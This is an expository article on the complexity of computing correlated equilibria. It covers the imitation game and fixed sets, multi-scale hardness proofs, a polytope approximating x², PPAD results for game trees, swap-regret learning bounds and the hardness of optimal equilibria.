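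Fixed sets relate to correlated equilibria through the imitation game, a standard construction for two players. Player 1 picks x and player 2 picks y, and their payoffs are

u₁(x, y) = −(x − y)² and u₂(x, y) = −(y − f(x))².

Player 1 wants to match y, and player 2 wants to match f(x). In a Nash equilibrium without randomization, x = y = f(x), so x is a fixed point. In a correlated equilibrium, the players do not know their targets for certain. The best guess under a squared penalty is the mean, so each recommended x must be the average of y given x, and each recommended y must be the average of f(x) given y. Every recommended x is therefore an average of values of f at recommended points, so the recommended values of x form a fixed set.

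Suppose f(x) is 0 for x up to 0.4875 and 1 for x from 0.5125, and rises in a straight line between them. Its fixed points are 0, 1/2 and 1. Here is a correlated equilibrium of the imitation game, with the probability of each pair of recommendations:

| | y = 1/4 | y = 3/4 |
|---|---|---|
| **x = 3/8** | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| **x = 5/8** | 1/8 | 3/8 |

When player 1 is told 5/8, they expect y to be 3/4 with probability 3/4 and 1/4 otherwise, so its mean is 5/8. When player 2 is told 3/4, they expect f(x) to be 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise, so its mean is 3/4. By symmetry, the other two recommendations are also correct. But neither 3/8 nor 5/8 is a fixed point, since f moves each by 3/8. Finding a correlated equilibrium of this game therefore doesn't immediately give a fixed point of f.

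### Several scales at once

To extract a fixed point anyway, Anagnostides and colleagues slow the function down. For a scale α between 0 and 1, let

f_α(x) = (1 − α)x + αf(x),

which moves x only a fraction α of the way to f(x). It has the same fixed points as f.

For cycles, a single small α is enough. If k points form a cycle of f_α, each step has length at most α (distances are root-mean-square over the coordinates), so all the points lie within kα of one another. The steps around the cycle add up to zero, so the displacements f(x) − x average to zero. If f stretches distances by a factor of at most L, these displacements differ from one another by at most (L + 1)kα, so each is nearly zero.

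A general fixed set can stay spread out at any single scale, because averaging can pull the points together as fast as f_α pushes them apart. In the example with two points, let p be the weight that each point gives to its own image, with 1 − p for the other point's image. The correlated equilibrium above has p = 5/8. For each p and α, this table shows how far f moves the points of the widest fixed set:

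| p | α = 1 | α = 1/100 | α = 1/10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **5/8** | 0.375 | 0 | 0 |
| **0.99** | 0.01 | 0.336 | 0 |
| **0.9999** | 0.0001 | 0.010 | 0.333 |

An algorithm that only had to find a fixed set at the scale 1/100 could choose p = 0.99 and return two points that f moves far. But the same p gives nearly fixed points at α = 1 and an exact fixed point at α = 1/10,000. Each row has only one scale at which the algorithm could return no fixed or nearly fixed points.

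The hardness proof therefore runs r copies of the function side by side, each at its own scale. The combined function g takes r blocks of coordinates and applies f_α to each block with that block's α. In a fixed set of g, the same weights have to work in every block. For a fixed choice of weights, two things happen as α goes to 0:

1. Each point becomes a weighted average of the points themselves, because f_α barely moves them. If the weights connect all the points, they must all coincide, since a point that lies farthest in some direction can only be an average of points that lie equally far.
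2. The displacements still average to zero. Since the points coincide, their common displacement is zero, and their common location is a fixed point.

A hardness proof needs a definite number of scales instead of a limit. Suppose a walk starts at one of the k points and moves between points with the given weights. The entropy of its endpoint measures how hard the endpoint is to predict. This entropy grows with the length of the walk but never exceeds log k. So among r walks of increasing length, one for each scale, at least one has entropy at most (log k)/r higher than the previous walk's. At that scale, the points the walk can reach lie close together, and one of them is almost fixed. A number of scales proportional to log k is enough, so if the scales shrink geometrically, the smallest is only polynomially small in k.

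The resulting theorem covers functions on the d-dimensional cube that can be evaluated in polynomial time and stretch distances by a bounded factor. For every constant C there is a constant c such that finding a fixed set with at most d^C points and error at most d^(−c) is PPAD-hard. The imitation game extends this result to correlated equilibria in two-player concave games. Anagnostides and colleagues also prove, without any unproved assumption, that an algorithm that can only query payoffs needs at least 2^(Ω(d/log d)) queries, which is roughly exponential in d. GPT-6.0 Astra supplied the argument with several scales after the researchers had spent most of a year on the problem.

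The more points we allow, the smaller the error has to be. If we apply f about 1/ε times from any starting point, the points visited form an approximate fixed set with error ε, because each point except the first is exactly the image of the one before it.

### A polytope that approximates x²

Payoffs in the imitation game are quadratic in a player's own strategy, so the game is concave but not polyhedral. Player 1's payoff is −(x − y)² = 2xy − x² − y². The term 2xy is already bilinear and player 1 cannot influence y², so only x² keeps the game from being polyhedral. Anagnostides and colleagues move x² from the payoff into the strategy set by adding a coordinate t, which is subtracted from player 1's payoff and which the inequalities require to be at least about x².

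The approximation uses the tent function T(x) = min(2x, 2 − 2x), which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Applying T repeatedly produces more and more teeth. The function

p_m(x) = x − T(x)/4 − T(T(x))/16 − …, with m terms after the x,

agrees with x² at all multiples of 2⁻ᵐ and is a straight line between them. For x = 0.3, where x² = 0.09, the approximation improves as follows:

| m | T applied m times | p_m(0.3) | Error |
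|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| **2** | 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| **3** | 0.4 | 0.09375 | 0.00375 |
| **4** | 0.8 | 0.090625 | 0.000625 |

Each additional term doubles the number of straight pieces and divides the largest possible error by four. The error is never more than 4^(−(m+1)).

To describe p_m with linear inequalities, give the player extra coordinates w₁, …, w_m and require, with w₀ = x, that

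wⱼ ≤ 2wⱼ₋₁ and wⱼ ≤ 2 − 2wⱼ₋₁ for j = 1, …, m,

t ≥ x − w₁/4 − w₂/16 − … − w_m/4ᵐ,

and that all coordinates lie between 0 and 1. The player wants t to be small and therefore wants the w's to be large. Lowering w₁ could make room for a larger w₂, but it never pays. If the player raises wⱼ by Δ, the later coordinates may have to fall by at most 2Δ, 4Δ, 8Δ and so on, but their weights shrink by a factor of four each time, so the gain outweighs the loss. The best choice is wⱼ = T(wⱼ₋₁) throughout, and the smallest possible t is then exactly p_m(x).

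There are 4m + 5 inequalities. For m = 30, that makes 125 inequalities in 32 dimensions, with a total encoding length of 5,483 bits, less than a kilobyte. Projecting the polytope onto the (x, t) plane gives a polygon with 1,073,741,826 sides. Each of the more than a billion corners on the polygon's lower boundary comes from at least one vertex of the polytope.

If player 1's payoff is 2xy − t, the best reply to y is the multiple of 2⁻ᵐ closest to y. With m = 30, player 1 matches y to about nine decimal places, even though the payoff is linear and the game's rules fit on a page. A payoff table with one strategy for each multiple of 2⁻³⁰ would need more than a billion rows for the same precision. Each extra binary digit of precision doubles the number of rows but adds only four inequalities to the polytope.

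The map f still contains products of coordinates of x, but a multilinear payoff cannot multiply two coordinates of the same player's strategy. Several more players each hold a copy of x and earn more the closer their copy is to the original. A term like x₁² becomes the product of x₁ in one player's copy and x₁ in another's. The construction starts from a polynomial map of constant degree, so a constant number of copies suffices, however many coordinates x has.

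### Support and accuracy

Let N be the encoding length of a polyhedral game with explicit rational inequalities and an explicit list of payoff terms. For every fixed C, Anagnostides and colleagues prove that finding an ε-correlated equilibrium supported on at most N^C profiles is PPAD-hard at two levels of accuracy:

- ε = 2^(−q(N)), where q is a suitable polynomial;
- ε = N^(−c), where the constant c > 0 may depend on C, given the PCP-for-PPAD theorem.

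Both results hold for a constant number of players. The problem is also in PPAD, so it is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium. An algorithm that runs in time polynomial in N and log(1/ε) can list only polynomially many profiles, so the result for exponentially small ε means that no such algorithm exists unless every PPAD problem can be solved in polynomial time. The same limits apply to finding any average of Nash equilibria, since such an average is a correlated equilibrium.

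The theorem might not apply to algorithms whose time is polynomial in N and 1/ε, because at accuracy N^(−c) such an algorithm might use far more than N^C profiles. Replacing the output list with a program that samples recommendations does not by itself avoid the hardness. With randomized reductions, the theorem on fixed sets extends to samplers with up to K possible outcomes, even if K is exponentially large, provided the error is at most a fixed negative power of K.

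The PCP-for-PPAD theorem concerns generalized circuits, which are networks of nodes with values between 0 and 1. A gate sets each node's value from at most two others, for example to their sum, and cycles are allowed. Finding values that approximately satisfy every gate is PPAD-hard. In 2016, Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein conjectured that the problem remains PPAD-hard when a constant fraction of the gates may fail completely.

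The conjecture matters for accuracy because the errors in the hardness proof are averages over all coordinates, and an average can be small even when the errors at a few gates are large. Guaranteeing that all d gates hold requires an average error of about 1/d or less. The number of scales then grows like d², and since the scales shrink geometrically, the smallest is exponentially small. If a constant fraction of the gates may fail, a constant average error is enough, so the number of scales is only logarithmic and ε can be polynomially small.

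An internal OpenAI model proved the conjecture in 2026. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists the proof as "A quasilinear PCP theorem for PPAD" among the results OpenAI released on October 6 with *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. "Quasilinear" means that the circuits with tolerated failures are longer than the original circuits by only logarithmic factors. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players*, cite the proof for its consequences for Nash equilibria in which some players may deviate profitably. Anagnostides and colleagues continue to state their result for ε = N^(−c) as conditional on the conjecture until human experts have checked OpenAI's proof.

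*Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits* (Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos, 2026) gives polynomial-time algorithms for the cases in which each gate may be off by 1/6 or more, or in which more than a fifth of the gates may fail. The theorem can therefore hold only for smaller errors and failure rates, unless every PPAD problem can be solved in polynomial time.

### Exact equilibria of game trees

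The polytope for x² is not the strategy set of a game tree, because the vertices of a sequence-form polytope have only zeros and ones as coordinates, while those of the x² polytope can be 2⁻ᵐ apart. The hardness theorem for polyhedral games therefore doesn't apply to game trees.

In November 2026, Cheval and colleagues, who used GPT Astra 6.2 to explore and derive their results, proved that finding an exact correlated equilibrium of a game tree with perfect recall is in PPAD, for any number of players. The equilibrium has rational probabilities and an encoding length polynomial in that of the tree. For example, Nash's three-player poker game has only an irrational Nash equilibrium, but it has a correlated equilibrium that one can write down exactly.

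The number of profiles in the equilibrium is at most

K = 1 + Σ dᵢ(dᵢ + 1),

where dᵢ is the dimension of player i's sequence-form polytope. Each player in Kuhn poker has dimension 6, so K = 1 + 42 + 42 = 85, compared with 4,096 pairs of plans. In the 13-card game, each dimension is 26 and K is 1,405, compared with about 4.5 quadrillion pairs. (Both games are zero-sum, so a linear program already solves them, but the bound is the same for any payoffs on these trees.)

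The construction has four steps:

1. Find an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium for a very small ε. By Etessami's theorem, this problem is in PPAD, and it is the only step that may take more than polynomial time.
2. Replace each player's strategy by an equivalent mix of at most dᵢ + 1 plans. If the mediator draws from these mixes independently, the result is an approximate correlated equilibrium.
3. Shorten the list of profiles to at most K without changing any player's gain from any deviation.
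4. Keep these profiles and recompute their probabilities with a linear program, so that no deviation gains anything at all.

Step 3 matters when there are many players. If 50 players each choose once between two actions, independent mixes can produce 2⁵⁰ profiles, while K is only 1 + 50 · 2 = 101. For each recommended plan, dᵢ numbers, which act as a payoff gradient, determine whether player i would gain by switching to another plan. Player i hears at most dᵢ + 1 different recommendations, so K − 1 numbers determine every gain of every player. By Carathéodory's theorem, K profiles are enough to reproduce the average of K − 1 numbers. The algorithm adds one player at a time and shortens the list after each, so it never has to list all 2⁵⁰ profiles.

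The linear program in step 4 must ensure that no player gains by switching to any of exponentially many alternative plans. It uses an auxiliary variable for each recommended plan and information set. These variables compute the best alternative backwards from the last decisions, much like the dual variables in the linear program for zero-sum games. The size of the program is polynomial in the size of the tree and the number of profiles. The program also makes it possible to verify in polynomial time that a given list of profiles and probabilities is a correlated equilibrium.

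### How denominators fix the precision

We still need to explain why the exact probabilities in step 4 exist. Step 1 only guarantees that no deviation gains more than ε, and some lists of profiles might support approximate equilibria but no exact one. Cheval and colleagues show that this cannot happen if ε is small enough, and the encoding length of the game determines how small ε must be.

We rescale the payoffs to lie between 0 and 1, and let B be the product of the denominators of all payoffs and chance probabilities in the tree. Every expected payoff of a profile of pure plans is then a whole number divided by B. Given a list of at most K profiles, let t be the smallest value such that some probabilities on the list keep every gain at or below t. This t is the optimal value of a linear program with at most K + 1 unknowns. Multiplying the constraints by B makes their coefficients whole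 numbers of absolute value at most B.

At a vertex, Cramer's rule gives t as a quotient of two whole-number determinants. If t is positive, the numerator is at least 1, and the denominator is at most ((K + 1)B)^(K+1). So t is either 0 or at least

η = 1/((K + 1)B)^(K+1).

t cannot lie strictly between 0 and η. If step 1 uses ε = η/2, the list from step 3 keeps every gain at or below η/2, so t must be 0 and exact probabilities exist.

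For Kuhn poker, rescaling turns the payoffs −2, −1, 1 and 2 into 0, 1/4, 3/4 and 1. The tree has 36 payoffs with denominator 4, counting both players, and six chance probabilities with denominator 6, so B = 4³⁶ · 6⁶, which has 27 digits. With K = 85, the required ε is (1/2) · (86B)⁻⁸⁶, or about 10⁻²⁴³². Writing ε takes about 8,080 binary digits, compared with 588 bits for the tree. This is far more precision than practical uses need, but the number of digits is polynomial in the encoding length of the game, and Etessami's theorem allows ε to be given in binary.

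### When the list must be short

Membership in PPAD is an upper bound on the problem's difficulty, and Cheval and colleagues also proved a matching lower bound for two players, but only when the algorithm must return a short list of profiles. Finding an exact correlated equilibrium is PPAD-complete if the list may contain at most (d₁ + 1)(d₂ + 1) profiles, which is 49 for Kuhn poker. An equilibrium within this limit always exists because a two-player Nash equilibrium needs no more profiles. The problem is also PPAD-complete when the limit is the larger of (d₁ + 1)(d₂ + 1) and the square of the number of nodes divided by 36.

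The proof starts from a payoff table with r actions per player for which finding an approximate Nash equilibrium is hard. It builds a game tree in which a fair coin, visible to both players, decides whether they play the payoff table or a matching game. In the matching game, each player chooses one of m labels, and player 1 wins if the labels agree, while player 2 wins if they differ. The players choose their labels one binary digit at a time and stop at the first disagreement, so this part of the tree has about 6m nodes instead of m² or more.

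In a correlated equilibrium of the matching game, a player's recommendation cannot reveal anything about the opponent's label. If player 1 knew that player 2 would choose some label with probability above 1/m, player 1 would choose that label too, and if player 2 knew that player 1 would choose some label with probability below 1/m, player 2 would choose that one. All m² pairs of labels are therefore equally likely, so the mediator needs at least m² profiles for the matching game alone.

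When r = 10 and m = 8,192, the limit on the list is (m + r − 1)² = 67,256,401, about 0.2% more than the m² = 67,108,864 profiles that the matching game needs. The mediator recommends whole plans, which cover both activities, so correlating the players' actions in the payoff table would require additional combinations. An entropy calculation shows that the limit leaves so little room for correlation that these actions are almost independent. Their separate distributions are therefore an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than 0.034 by changing strategy when payoffs lie between 0 and 1.

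This argument needs a tight limit on the length of the list. If the list could be twice as long as m², the calculation would allow the players' actions in the payoff table to be strongly correlated, and the proof would establish little about Nash equilibria. Polynomial-time algorithms can return lists of any polynomial length, so the theorem does not rule out such algorithms.

The complexity of finding any exact correlated equilibrium in a game tree with perfect recall therefore remains open when there is no prescribed limit on the number of profiles. The problem is in PPAD, but nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm or proved that it is PPAD-hard, even for two players. Having exponentially many plans does not by itself make the problem hard. Anagnostides and colleagues report that it is tractable in Markov games with a fixed number of players and rounds that end after a given time,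 although a plan in those games must also specify what to do after each possible history.

### Approximation and learning

For any constant ε, an ε-correlated equilibrium can be computed in polynomial time. In 2024, Dagan, Daskalakis, Fishelson and Golowich, and independently Peng and Rubinstein, found learning algorithms that keep swap regret (the average gain from the best rule for replacing past choices) low even for large strategy sets. When every player's swap regret is at most ε, their average play is an ε-correlated equilibrium. Roughly, the algorithms run about 1/ε ordinary learners at once, each updating its strategy much less often than the one before, and mix the learners' choices.

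The regret of these algorithms falls only as 1/log T over T rounds, so the number of rounds needed to reach error ε is exponential in 1/ε. If it were exactly e^(1/ε), an error of 10% would take about 22,000 rounds, an error of 5% about 485 million, and an error of 1% a 44-digit number. The algorithms give a polynomial-time approximation scheme (PTAS) but not an FPTAS.

Anagnostides and colleagues proved that no learning algorithm can do fundamentally better. In some game trees of dimension d, guaranteeing a swap regret below a certain inverse polynomial in d takes a number of rounds exponential in a power of d. The bound holds even if the learner has unlimited computing power and the opponent fixes all payoffs in advance. It does not rely on unproved assumptions about PPAD or anything else, because the obstacle is the information the learner lacks when it must commit to a strategy in each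 round before seeing what it will earn.

An algorithm that can read the whole game tree faces no such restriction. It might compute a correlated equilibrium without simulating players who learn, so the lower bound does not settle the open case. But the bound does rule out the approach that works for payoff tables, where players with few pure strategies can reach low swap regret in polynomially many rounds. Outside game theory, Fishelson, Golowich, Mohri and Schneider used the bound to prove that calibrated forecasting, in which predicted probabilities must match observed frequencies, can take exponentially many rounds when the forecasts have many dimensions.

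### The best correlated equilibrium

A mediator may want an equilibrium with a high total payoff. For a payoff table, finding one that maximizes total payoff is no harder than finding an arbitrary one, since the same linear program can maximize total payoff subject to Aumann's inequalities. In game trees, the two problems are very different. Von Stengel and Forges showed in 2008 that finding a correlated equilibrium with the largest total payoff is NP-hard, even in two-player games without chance moves.

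Later results are much stronger. In a 2026 paper on optimal correlated equilibria, Cheval and colleagues proved that deciding whether some correlated equilibrium has a total payoff above a given threshold is PSPACE-hard, or at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with polynomial memory. The same decision is only NP-complete for several weaker kinds of correlated equilibrium. Later that year, Florian Horn proved that the problem for full correlated equilibria is EXP-complete in trees with chance moves, so no algorithm can solve it in polynomial time, even if P = NP.

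A list of polynomially many profiles is easy to check, so if every achievable total payoff had an equilibrium with such a list, the decision problem would be in NP. Horn's result therefore implies that, unless NP equals EXP, some game trees have total payoffs that a mediator can reach only by mixing more than polynomially many profiles. Each of these trees still has some correlated equilibrium that mixes at most K profiles.
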